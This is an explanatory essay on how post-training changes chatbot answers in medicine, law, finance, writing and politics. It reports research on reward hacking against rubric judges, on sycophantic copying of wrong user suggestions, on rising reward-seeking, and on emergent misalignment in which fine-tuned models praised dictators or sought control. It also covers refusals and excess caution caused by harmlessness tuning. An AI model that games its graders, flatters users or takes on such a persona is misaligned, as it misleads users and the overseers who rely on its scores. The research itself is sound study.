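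These statements are about evaluation and don't show whether OpenAI used physicians' criteria as rewards. Karan Singhal, who runs its health AI team, wrote that HealthBench should help "incentivize models that benefit humanity", but a benchmark can do that even if it isn't used for training, by giving developers a score to compete on.

Leading developers probably train with expert rubrics. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told CNN that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use "large armies of people" for reinforcement learning, and Gold describes Mercor's rubric grades as part of that training. Workers' accounts fit this description. But this evidence doesn't show that a rubric caused any particular answer. If a chatbot replies with a question about the patient's age, the cause could be a rubric, demonstrations by doctors, a published rule about clarifying questions or its pretraining text.

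The most complete public accounts of rubric training come from Scale AI and Surge AI, which mostly used small open models. Both companies sell expert data, so they have an interest in finding that it works, but Scale AI's researchers also produced the strongest evidence against rubrics.

### Longer answers and lenient judges

Criteria that are easy to check can displace those that require judgement. An extreme case is IFEval, an older test of instruction following that uses only automatic checks, such as word counts and forbidden characters. Mehta and colleagues note that nonsense can pass if it contains no commas and no letter "c". Rubrics for medical advice are far richer, but listing what an answer should contain is still easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong.

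*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured this imbalance at Scale AI. In a large collection of rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. The rubrics physicians wrote for HealthBench were less skewed, but 76.1% of their weight still rewarded inclusion.

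In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on medical prompts with a strong judge. Three leading models then compared its answers with those of the starting model, once with the rubric and once without. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and concision by 2.91. The trained model's answers were much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

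The long fever reply that scored 11 shows how this can happen. Its score would rise further if the rubric also gave credit for mentioning fluids, rest, thermometers and paracetamol. The "is short" criterion, with a weight of 3, would do little to offset that.

This is strong evidence that a rubric score can rise while answers get worse. The evidence about the cause is weaker, because the researchers didn't test whether training on a rubric with more penalties would stop the decline. The judges without a rubric were also models, which may be biased towards short replies. But the researchers saw the same pattern on HealthBench, so the 31% gain in *Rubrics as Rewards* doesn't by itself show that the answers became better overall.

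Surge AI's researchers inspected answers from before and after training and reported no systematic decline, but they gave no figures. Their expert-written criteria and tests of the judge may have helped, though a comparison without the rubric would be more convincing.

A model can also learn what its judge wrongly accepts. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the training with GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper judge, which Gunjal and colleagues had used. At regular intervals, they asked the three leading models to check the criteria that the judge had just begun to mark as met. Early in medical training, all three rejected 39% of these new marks, and by the end they rejected 65%. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

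In about a third of the mistakes, a criterion required two things and the judge accepted one. In others, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied. A's eight points depend on this leniency. "See a doctor if it lasts" names one warning sign at most, and a stricter judge would cut A's score to 3. C would then win whether the question about age was worth 6 points or 4. Under the lenient judge, adding the missing signs to A would earn the model no more points.

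A better judge reduces this problem but can't settle disagreements between the experts who write the criteria. Mercor hired comedians from the Harvard Lampoon, a student humour magazine, to write rubrics for jokes, and found that people differ about what is funny. Foody proposed finding experts who know how humour varies from place to place. Medicine could use local rubrics too, since a two-day fever is more alarming where malaria is common. Physicians there might give "see a doctor today" enough weight for B to win.

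## What changes in medicine, law, finance, software, writing and politics

Suppose one chatbot usually tells people with a two-day fever to see a doctor that day (answer B), while another usually tells them to rest (answer A). Post-training could explain the difference, but so could pretraining data, model size or system prompts. Comparing models from different companies can't separate these causes. Testing the same model before and after a training stage gives much better evidence of what that stage did.

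Researchers who train a model themselves know what they changed. When they instead compare a developer's base model with its released assistant version, the two are usually separated by several stages, such as SFT, preference training and safety training, so any difference reflects post-training as a whole.

The Scale AI experiment with medical rubrics compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after training. Training made its medical answers more complete, but also longer and less accurate. In the software example, three older Claude models offered to teach a student who had asked for a sorting function. That example compares models from different vendors, so Anthropic's post-training may not be the reason they offered.

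Law, finance and writing have larger before-and-after measurements. The political tests that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 compare finished models.

### Law: whether an insurance policy covers a loss

US judges often interpret a contract or statute by asking how an ordinary speaker of English would understand it. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a dispute over a contractor's insurance. He reasoned that models learn from such a wide range of writing, from novels to gossip rags, that they can predict how people use words. His argument is about pretraining, but chatbots also go through post-training, which has other aims.

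Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 138 insurance scenarios. In one, a policy covers "accessories" in a car, and the driver claims for a satellite navigation system damaged in an accident. More than 1,300 US English speakers had already judged the scenarios, giving about 30 judgements for each. Both verdicts are acceptable where those people split, but where they mostly agreed, the minority verdict is hard to defend as ordinary meaning. For example, only 17% thought that cover for a sudden flow of water from an "internal source" extended to paint leaking from a cracked bathtub, yet GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage.

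The table shows how many of the 138 losses each model classified as covered when given a plain yes-or-no question. A majority of people considered the loss covered in 84 of the 138 cases.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 28 | 59 |
| Llama 8B | 80 | 0 |
| Llama 3B | 127 | 53 |
| Llama 1B | 138 | 138 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 70 | 53 |
| Gemma-7b | 39 | 131 |

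These are before-and-after comparisons, though the 70B pair is imperfect because it compares base Llama 3.1 with tuned Llama 3.3. Tuning changed the count for five of the six models, but in no consistent direction. A policyholder would do much better with the tuned Gemma than with the base one, and would lose every claim with the tuned Llama 8B.

Base Llama 8B's probabilities were barely related to how people judged each scenario, even though its total of 80 verdicts of coverage was close to the public's 84. Purushothama and colleagues measured how much of the variation in human opinion each model's probabilities accounted for, using whichever of nine question wordings suited the model best. The figure was 4% for base Llama 8B and 20% for the tuned version. It also rose after tuning for Llama 70B (from 25% to 52%) and OLMo (from 7% to 18%), but fell for Gemma (from 10% to 6%).

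So tuning can make a model better at telling strong claims from weak ones but also too strict overall. Tuned Llama 70B answered "covered" in 59 scenarios, far fewer than people did. But when the researchers counted a loss as covered even if "covered" was up to 0.28 less probable than "not covered", the model matched the human majority on 79% of scenarios. Answering "covered" every time would have matched it on 61%. The fever question has a similar threshold. Two models could rank patients by urgency in the same order and still differ on how urgent a case must be before they switch from A to B.

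The wording of the question mattered as much as the training. In 2,061 of 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, the model gave both verdicts across the nine wordings. Changing "do you agree that John is covered" to "do you agree that John is not covered" shifted the share of losses that Llama 70B judged covered by 44 percentage points for the base version and 46 for the tuned one. Some wordings contained double negatives that people also find difficult, so part of this is confusion rather than a different reading of the policy. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, the models gave a unanimous verdict only a third of the time.

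Purushothama and colleagues describe similar results from Choi, who tested 2,000 paraphrases of each of five legal scenarios and found that models trained in different ways were all sensitive to phrasing. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, showed that very subtle changes to a judge's prompt can reverse a chatbot's reading. They conclude that judges shouldn't ask chatbots directly what a legal text means but could use them to look for missed arguments. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Judges Shouldn’t Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, object that private interests shape the models. The insurance counts show that a company's post-training can change most of the verdicts without anyone intending it, but they aren't evidence that any company favoured insurers or policyholders on purpose.

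Most of these models are small by current standards, and the researchers read each verdict from the first word of the reply. A newer chatbot that reasons before answering may be steadier. Only GPT-4 and tuned Llama 70B, among the largest models tested, accounted for more than half of the variation in human opinion.

### Finance: how much risk to take

In finance the acceptable set is often a range. One sensible adviser might put 40% of a client's savings in shares and another 60%.

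Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, gave models $10 and asked how much they would invest in an asset with an even chance of doubling the money or losing it all. On average the asset returns what was invested, so the best choice depends on the investor's attitude to risk, and no answer is a mistake in itself. Someone who dislikes risk should invest nothing, someone who enjoys it should invest everything, and someone indifferent to it has no reason to choose any particular amount.

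Thirty models were each asked 100 times how much of $10 to invest. Their average investments ranged from $0.71 for Llama-2-70b-chat to the full $10 for baichuan-vicuna-7b. Because the models came from different developers, the comparison shows how much their answers vary but not why.

The researchers then fine-tuned a version of Mistral 7B themselves, so they could compare its investments before and after training. They used question-and-answer pairs meant to teach harmlessness, helpfulness or honesty. In a typical harmlessness example, a user asks how to build a bomb and the assistant declines. The starting model invested $6.98 on average. After harmlessness training it invested exactly $5 all 100 times, and after helpfulness training it invested $4.98 on average. The version trained on all three invested $1.82.

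The same shift appeared when the models divided money between a fund tracking US shares and government bonds. Given average returns from past recessions, the starting model put 43% in shares and the version trained on all three qualities put in 4%. With returns from other periods, the figures were 54% and 35%. Even when told to be risk-loving, the trained version invested less than the other versions given the same instruction.

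Ouyang and colleagues also had the models read company earnings calls and predict, on a scale from −1 to 1, whether each firm would cut or raise its capital spending. The average prediction fell from 0.124 to 0.001, and the predictions of the version trained on all three qualities were no longer significantly related to what firms later spent. Training on just one of the qualities made the predictions more informative, so the relationship was lost because the qualities were combined, not because the model was fine-tuned.

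The size of the effect is uncertain because some of the shift could come from fine-tuning on a tiny dataset rather than from the values in it. The full training set had only about 135 examples, and none of the five models compared was trained on the same amount of neutral text. The starting model was a version of Mistral that OpenPipe, a fine-tuning company, had already optimised, so it may not strictly be a base model. The paper describes this model's stated attitude as mostly risk-neutral in one place and mostly risk-loving in another, so the investment figures are the better guide.

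In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) found much smaller changes in a before-and-after comparison of released models. They used a standard 13-question survey of risk tolerance, in which a higher score means more tolerance. One question offers a sure $1,000 or a choice of gambles, the riskiest being a 5% chance of $100,000. That gamble pays $5,000 on average, so being cautious lowers the expected payoff, unlike in the $10 test.

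| Model | Plain prompt | Told to be aggressive | Told to be cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Instruct | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Instruct | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 |

With a plain prompt, both Instruct versions were slightly more cautious than their base versions, but all four scores fall in the survey's "average" band. The larger change was in steerability. The gap between Llama's aggressive and cautious scores grew from about 10 points to 27, and Qwen's from 20 to 29. Ouyang and colleagues found the opposite: training left a caution that instructions couldn't remove. The training data may explain the difference, since the Llama and Qwen assistants were trained on large and varied sets of instructions, while the Mistral model was trained only on a small set of ethical examples.

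Post-training can also push a model towards risk. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports before-and-after tests of models trained on a written description of a character. In one set of results, training for caution raised a model's score on questions about risk aversion from 0.53 to 0.95, while training for risk-seeking lowered it to 0.19. Post-training therefore does not necessarily produce the caution that Ouyang and colleagues found, and the result depends heavily on what the training examples teach.

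### Finance: how much a client's answer counts

A good adviser adapts to the client, so the level of risk a model recommends by default may matter less than how its advice changes with what the client tells it. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) studied this in seven recent models from five companies, using a US survey that asked the same households in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take, on a four-level scale. The answer changed in 41% of households, although the average barely moved.

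The researchers gave each model 800 of these households' profiles twice, changing only the risk answer. For households whose answer changed, the recommended share of stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so random variation explains little of the shift.

Across all 800 households, including those that gave the same answer both times, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the smallest average change, at 10.5 points, and Mistral Large 4 the largest, at 16.3. The similarity between companies is more striking than the differences. One extra level of stated risk tolerance added 19.5 to 28.5 points to the recommended share of stocks, while real households one level apart differ by about 10 points in the share they hold. That comparison is loose, since people often leave their savings where they are. But Bakshi and colleagues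 also cite work by Rumpf and others in which a model's advice was about three times as sensitive to stated risk tolerance as human advisers' advice.

How far should the advice move? Bakshi and colleagues borrow a formula from the theory of psychological testing, which treats an answer as a true attitude plus noise:

estimated attitude = attitude predicted from the facts + λ × (stated answer − attitude predicted from the facts)

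The facts include age, income and wealth. The weight on the client's answer, λ, depends on how consistently people repeat their answers, and in this survey it is 0.33. If a client's circumstances suggest level 2 and the client answers 3, the best estimate is 2.33. Discounting answers this way would cut the changes in advice by a factor of 2.4 to 3.3. But the formula treats most of the change between surveys as noise, and some people may really have become more cautious after the 2008 financial crisis.

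A model that discounts a client's answer about risk can also override the client. Adding a warning that risk answers are noisy made some models steadier, but it also raised the share they recommended putting in stocks from 4% to 22% for clients who had said they would take no risk at all. Asking a clarifying question worked better. In a scripted test where the client corrected a mistaken answer, one question reduced the change in advice from 33.5 points to 1.9, and the models still responded when the client confirmed a real change of mind. Fever answer C relies on the same idea.

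Models from different vendors differ more visibly when they have no client to adapt to. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) gave investor questionnaires to three model families and found that Gemini was moderate, Llama more conservative and GPT moderately aggressive. All three took more risk when told to answer as a young or wealthy person. None of these cross-vendor studies shows whether post-training caused the pattern. The similarity in how seven models respond to a client's answer may have a common cause, perhaps the standard advice found throughout their pretraining text.

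### Writing: the words raters like

Two summaries of the same research can be equally accurate and long but use different words. Since chatbots became popular, readers have noticed that words such as "delve" and "intricate" appear far more often in scientific writing. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) investigated whether preference training is responsible.

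One study compared Llama 3.2-3B before and after fine-tuning by giving its base and Instruct versions the first half of each of 9,853 biomedical abstracts to continue. The abstracts came from papers from 2020, before language-model chatbots were widely available. Each version wrote more than two million words.

| Word | Base, uses per million words | Instruct, uses per million words |
|---|---|---|
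| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 |

The percentage increases are very large (over 8,000% for "nuanced"), but they start from very low rates. A rate of 0.6 per million is one or two uses in the whole collection. The method also picks up accidental increases. "Radar" rose by about 2,600% because a few abstracts happened to be about radar and only the Instruct version stayed on the subject.

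Still, the overall pattern is convincing evidence that post-training moved this model's vocabulary away from that of scientists and towards the style people now associate with chatbots. Juzek and Ward found 814 words that the Instruct version used significantly more than the base version. It also used 813 of them significantly more than the human scientists had in the second halves of their abstracts. The list included 28 of the 32 words that earlier researchers had identified as typical of AI writing.

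Showing that preference training was responsible is harder. Meta used DPO on its Llama 3 assistants, but the Instruct version also went through instruction tuning and safety training. Juzek and Ward consider human feedback the most plausible cause and tested this with an experiment designed to resemble the work of paid raters. They had Llama Instruct write hundreds of versions of 50 abstracts, removed any that contained the most notorious AI words, and chose 30 pairs that matched in content and length but differed in how many of the listed words they used. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. After they removed participants who were careless or answered too fast, 213 remained.

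These raters chose the version with more of the listed words 52.4% of the time. Training can greatly amplify such a small preference. If a model began equally likely to write either version and training reached its optimum with β at 0.1, it would write the favoured version 72% of the time. With β at 0.01, it would do so more than 99.9% of the time.

But the evidence for the preference is weaker than it looks. Juzek and Ward's main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each participant gave about 20 and each pair received about 135. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and pairs, but for that model they report whether the share differs significantly from zero rather than from 50%. By that model's figures, 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, a difference that chance could plausibly produce.

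"Nuanced" doesn't fit the explanation well either. It had the largest increase of any word, but in pairs where the wordier version contained it, raters chose that version only 46.6% of the time, against 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward, who hadn't planned this analysis, suggest that the word may have stuck out to participants. People who have learned to recognise a chatbot's habits may dislike words that earlier raters rewarded. SFT could also have contributed to the increase, because a model fine-tuned on other models' text can pick up their vocabulary without any rater having preferred it.

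If raters are responsible, it matters whom a company hires. Most of the published complaints about "delve" come from researchers in the Global North. Juzek and Ward point out that word choices could match what paid raters expect and still irritate users. They also note that nearly all the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots arrived, and that raters tend to be young, so models may be speeding up a change already under way.

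### Politics: what counts as balanced

In politics, which answers are acceptable depends heavily on who decides. A user who asks why conservatives oppose immigration could reasonably get a summary of conservative arguments, a summary of both sides, or a question about which policy they have in mind. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test in late 2025 with criteria for a good answer.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each question running from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposite political positions, such as one essay for a policy and one against it.

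| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the grader scores | One reply | Two replies to opposing requests |
| What counts against a model | Dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving its own opinion, one-sided coverage, refusing without good reason | Helping one side more than the other, leaving out opposing views, refusing |
| Grader | GPT-5 Thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The two tests could rate the same model differently. Suppose a model answers an angry liberal with an angry liberal essay and an angry conservative with an equally angry and detailed conservative one. Anthropic's main measure compares the depth, engagement and evidence of the two replies, so the pair could score well. Both replies would lose marks on OpenAI's test, because each amplifies the user's position. A cautious model that gives every user the same short summary of both sides might do well on OpenAI's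 test but badly on Anthropic's, where a model is supposed to write the persuasive essay when asked.

OpenAI compared only its own models. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the worst scores for the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower, or perhaps 0.03 to 0.04 points. OpenAI built the test partly to guide training, but it didn't compare a model before and after a single training stage. GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the results don't show which change helped.

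OpenAI found almost no bias in its models on neutral questions and moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. The models showed more bias on charged liberal questions than on charged conservative ones. The most common faults were stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully and amplifying the user's language. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias, but that figure is low mainly because few conversations are about politics.

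Anthropic's comparison is cross-vendor. Its post doesn't give every figure in the text, so some entries below are only upper limits.

| Model | Even-handed | Mentions opposing views | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | below 31% | below 9% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | below 31% | below 9% |
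| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Gemini scores highest on even-handedness, Claude Opus 4.1 on opposing views and Grok 4 on willingness to answer. Anthropic treats even-handedness as the main measure and considers the top four models roughly equal on it. Mentioning opposing views isn't always better, since someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want counterarguments in it. Small details can also change the ranking. Anthropic first reported that Sonnet 4.5 scored 28% on opposing views, behind Grok 4 and Llama 4, then corrected the figure to 35%, ahead of both.

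The test also doesn't isolate the effect of training. Anthropic used a system prompt to tell its own models to be even-handed, and it ran Grok and Llama with their published system prompts. It ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic says system prompts can appreciably change the result, so some of GPT-5's lower score could come from the missing prompt.

Anthropic trains for this behaviour. Since early 2024 it has used reinforcement learning to reward replies that fit written character traits, one of which is to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Post-training therefore plausibly contributed to Claude's scores, but confirming this would require scores for a version of Claude without the training, which Anthropic didn't publish.

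Anthropic wrote the test and used Claude, its own model, to grade the replies. To check for favouritism, it had GPT-5 grade some of the same replies using the same written instructions, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the largest disagreement concerned Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of replies as even-handed when one was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Claude did not accept such pairs.

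Andrew Hall and two co-authors measured bias as users perceive it, by asking them how slanted they found models' answers. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning, and that a small change to the prompt produced more neutral answers that more users trusted. By this measure, a model could treat both sides identically and still count as biased if users think the facts it cites favour one side.

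An executive order from President Trump requires companies that do business with the US government to keep their chatbots free of political bias. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), the order's definition of bias leans towards the government's own position on disputed issues such as diversity programmes. A model trained to be unbiased by that definition could score worse on Anthropic's test, which measures whether a model argues both sides equally well.

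### How the fields compare

Post-training often makes a model's answers more definite. In the insurance study, the probabilities that base Gemma-7b gave its verdicts ranged from 0.19 to 0.49, while the tuned version's ranged from 0 to 1. When Wang and colleagues used standard economic formulas to predict models' choices between gambles, the best formula was right about 70% of the time for base Llama-3.1-8B and 94% of the time for the Instruct version. Consistency makes a model easier to test and rely on, but it doesn't make the model's default a good one, as when tuned Llama 8B rejected all 138 insurance claims.

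The change is more predictable in some fields than in others. In finance, its direction seems to follow from the training examples, and in writing, the Llama assistant's vocabulary moved towards words that researchers had already seen in other chatbots. Legal verdicts went up for some models and down for others, with no obvious reason in the training. Law is therefore the most worrying case for someone relying on a single model, because knowing that the model had been tuned wouldn't help them guess which way its verdicts had moved.

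These fields also differ in whether a user can get another acceptable answer. An investor can ask a modern assistant for cautious or aggressive advice and will usually get it. Someone who notices and dislikes the word "nuanced" can tell the model not to use it. A judge has less control, because rephrasing the question may change the verdict for reasons unrelated to the law.

Only some fields have an outside standard for checking a model's answers. In law, researchers can survey ordinary speakers to check a model's reading of "landscaping", and in finance, a client can correct advice that misjudges their attitude to risk. But Anthropic acknowledges there is no agreed definition of political bias, so a company that trains a model for political balance also has to decide what balance means.

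## How a reward in one setting changes answers in others

Suppose physicians reward answer C, which asks about age and other illness, but only on questions about fevers. A user then asks the trained model whether insurance covers a leaking bathtub, and it asks which policy they have, although nobody rewarded that reply. The scope of a reward is the set of prompts on which developers give it, but the reward can change behaviour on a much wider set. The same weights produce every answer, so an update that makes C more likely after a question about a fever also changes the probabilities of answers to other prompts, if only slightly.

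### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward that changed answers well outside the setting it applied to. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Staff checked it for verbal tics and included "goblin" and "gremlin" at the request of a safety researcher who had come across the words a few times. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. Nobody was very worried at first, because mentioning a goblin does not necessarily make an answer worse.

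The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time staff found that the goblin mentions were concentrated in replies using the "Nerdy" personality. Users could choose this personality, whose system prompt asked for a playful and wise mentor. Nerdy replies were 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so the rate of mentions per response was about 78 times as high as in other replies.

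The system prompt could explain some of this, but not why mentions of goblins increased from one model to the next. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model wrote to the same task during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers without them. This percentage doesn't show how much higher the scores were.

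OpenAI gave this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But staff found that over training, mentions of the words rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. As a made-up example, if mentions rose from 3% to 9% of Nerdy replies, they would rise from about 0.04% to 0.12% of other replies. Training seems to have multiplied the odds of mentioning a goblin by a similar factor in both settings, but goblins were still rare for most users.

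Developers often reuse a model's answers as SFT data, and this can strengthen a habit further. OpenAI describes a loop of five steps.

| Step | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|
| 1. Training rewards a playful style | It had designed the reward for this purpose |
| 2. Some rewarded answers contain the tic | The reward favoured creature words in most datasets |
| 3. The tic appears more often in sampled answers | Mentions rose with and without the Nerdy prompt |
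| 4. Sampled answers become SFT data | GPT-5.5's SFT data contained many goblins and gremlins |
| 5. The model produces the tic more readily | GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4, though it never launched with a Nerdy setting |

The observations are solid, but OpenAI inferred the causal links between them. It doesn't report training a copy of the model without the Nerdy reward, so some other reward that favoured whimsical metaphors could have raised mentions in both conditions. It also doesn't report retraining GPT-5.5 without the creature examples to measure how much they contributed. Still, OpenAI's explanation is the most likely one, because the Nerdy reward favoured these mentions and goblins were concentrated in Nerdy replies.

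OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. Removing a personality doesn't change the model's weights, so the drop shows the effect of the system prompt. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out data containing creature words, which by then included raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to its Codex prompt to avoid mentioning the creatures.

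Filtering the training data may not be enough to remove a habit. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied habits such as confusion about the date in a version of Google's Gemini trained only with SFT. Much of the confusion came from the teacher model that had written the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the habit, but deleting the same prompts didn't, evidently because the remaining examples were enough to pass it on. A word is much easier to find than confusion about dates, but a filter for "goblin" could still leave plenty of text in the style that produced the word.

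### How an unrewarded trait rises

A formula for this kind of side effect appears in Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. A trait is anything that can be scored in an answer, such as the presence of the word "goblin". Let s be 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for the rest, and let ω be an answer's probability after a training update divided by its probability before. Then

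change in the trait's frequency = covariance of ω and s

The covariance is positive when answers with the trait gain more probability than other answers. Biologists call this relationship the Price equation, which describes how the average level of a trait changes under natural selection.

In the fever example, suppose half of the C answers open with "Sorry to hear that", compared with a tenth of the other answers. If training raises the probability of C from 0.20 to 0.60 and lowers the others in proportion, sympathetic openings rise from 18% to 34% of replies, even though the rubric has no criterion about sympathy.

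Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on a small Qwen model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each training prompt included a suggestion from the user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test, a simple form of sycophancy. With four options, copying a suggestion that is right half the time earns more reward than guessing, so training reinforced the copying. The formula's running total closely matched the measured change.

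However, the formula is true by algebra, and calculating ω requires the updated model. The formula shows which answers gained probability, but it can't predict whether a reward for Nerdy replies will affect ordinary ones. That depends on how much the update changes ω outside the reward's scope, which someone has to measure.

In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework with a similar aim. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as a way to measure the training pressures that make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause of a bad trait. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments.

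A simple count makes the prediction plausible. Suppose a training run has 10,000 updates, spread evenly across the kinds of task it covers. With ten kinds, a habit that helps with only one is useful in about 1,000 updates. With a thousand kinds, it is useful in about ten. A strategy that works on every task is useful in all 10,000 either way. Asking about age mostly helps in medicine, but working out what the grader will reward, which is called reward-seeking, can help with medicine, contracts and jokes.

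In *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, enough variety in training can likewise make reward-seeking dominant, even if it starts out very rare. Apollo Research and OpenAI have reported that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking as training goes on. That fits the prediction but doesn't show that variety caused the increase.

### From insecure code to dictators

The effects of fine-tuning on examples can also spread to other settings, without any reward. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 6,000 examples of insecure code written in response to prompts that hadn't asked for it to be insecure. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about unrelated topics. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected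 questions, compared with 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that this effect didn't appear in the controls, which were trained either on secure code or on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause it.

Later work has produced the same effect with other data. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises experiments by Turner and colleagues in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports recommendations made Qwen, Llama and Gemma models broadly misaligned. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that, for GPT-4o, about 75% of the examples had to be bad to produce the effect when the subject was code, but only about 25% when it was health advice.

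One explanation is that the model already learned something like a villain's character in pretraining, and fine-tuning makes it more active. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by looking for directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to such a character. Removing them throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model without that fine-tuning raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%. This is strong causal evidence, though only for one model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the cause as contested, and points out that training on insecure code tends to produce control-seeking while training on bad advice tends to produce harmful recommendations, a difference that a single villain character wouldn't obviously explain.

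Training on harmless examples can also change a model's answers on other topics. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to give birds their 19th-century names, and the model began to express 19th-century opinions about women.

Good behaviour can also spread. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, added a small amount of training for traits such as honesty and openness to correction to an otherwise standard reinforcement learning run at OpenAI. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks than a model given the same amount of training without this addition. When the added conversations were all about health, the model also improved on tests of deception and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) outside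 health. A model whose added data excluded health and science still improved on health conversations graded with physicians' rubrics.

This is closer to real post-training than training on 6,000 examples of bad code is. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an argument by Minder and colleagues that training only on narrow data doesn't realistically represent full training. But the OpenAI conversations were written to bring out general traits. It would be more surprising if a reward for one particular medical answer, such as C, had made the model more honest about code.

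### Preferences with no opinions in them

Two researchers at Stanford tested whether raters' votes on ordinary conversations can pass opinions to a model, as bird names can. They used PRISM, the collection of conversations that Broukhim and colleagues also used, and kept only conversations that hadn't been steered towards values or controversy. They took about 600 preference pairs per country from raters in the US, the UK, Chile and Mexico. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of a small Qwen model for each country, and compared the models' answers to international survey questions with real public opinion.

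Training with a country's raters did not detectably move a model toward that country's opinions. The US and UK models matched their own country's opinions slightly better than the others, the Chilean and Mexican models slightly worse, and every confidence interval included zero. All four models were closest to US and UK opinion, whichever raters had trained them. Some style may have carried over, since the US model used more colons and the UK model more question marks. But only three of 22 style measures differed reliably, and about one would be expected to differ by chance. A classifier told the two models' texts apart with 53% accuracy.

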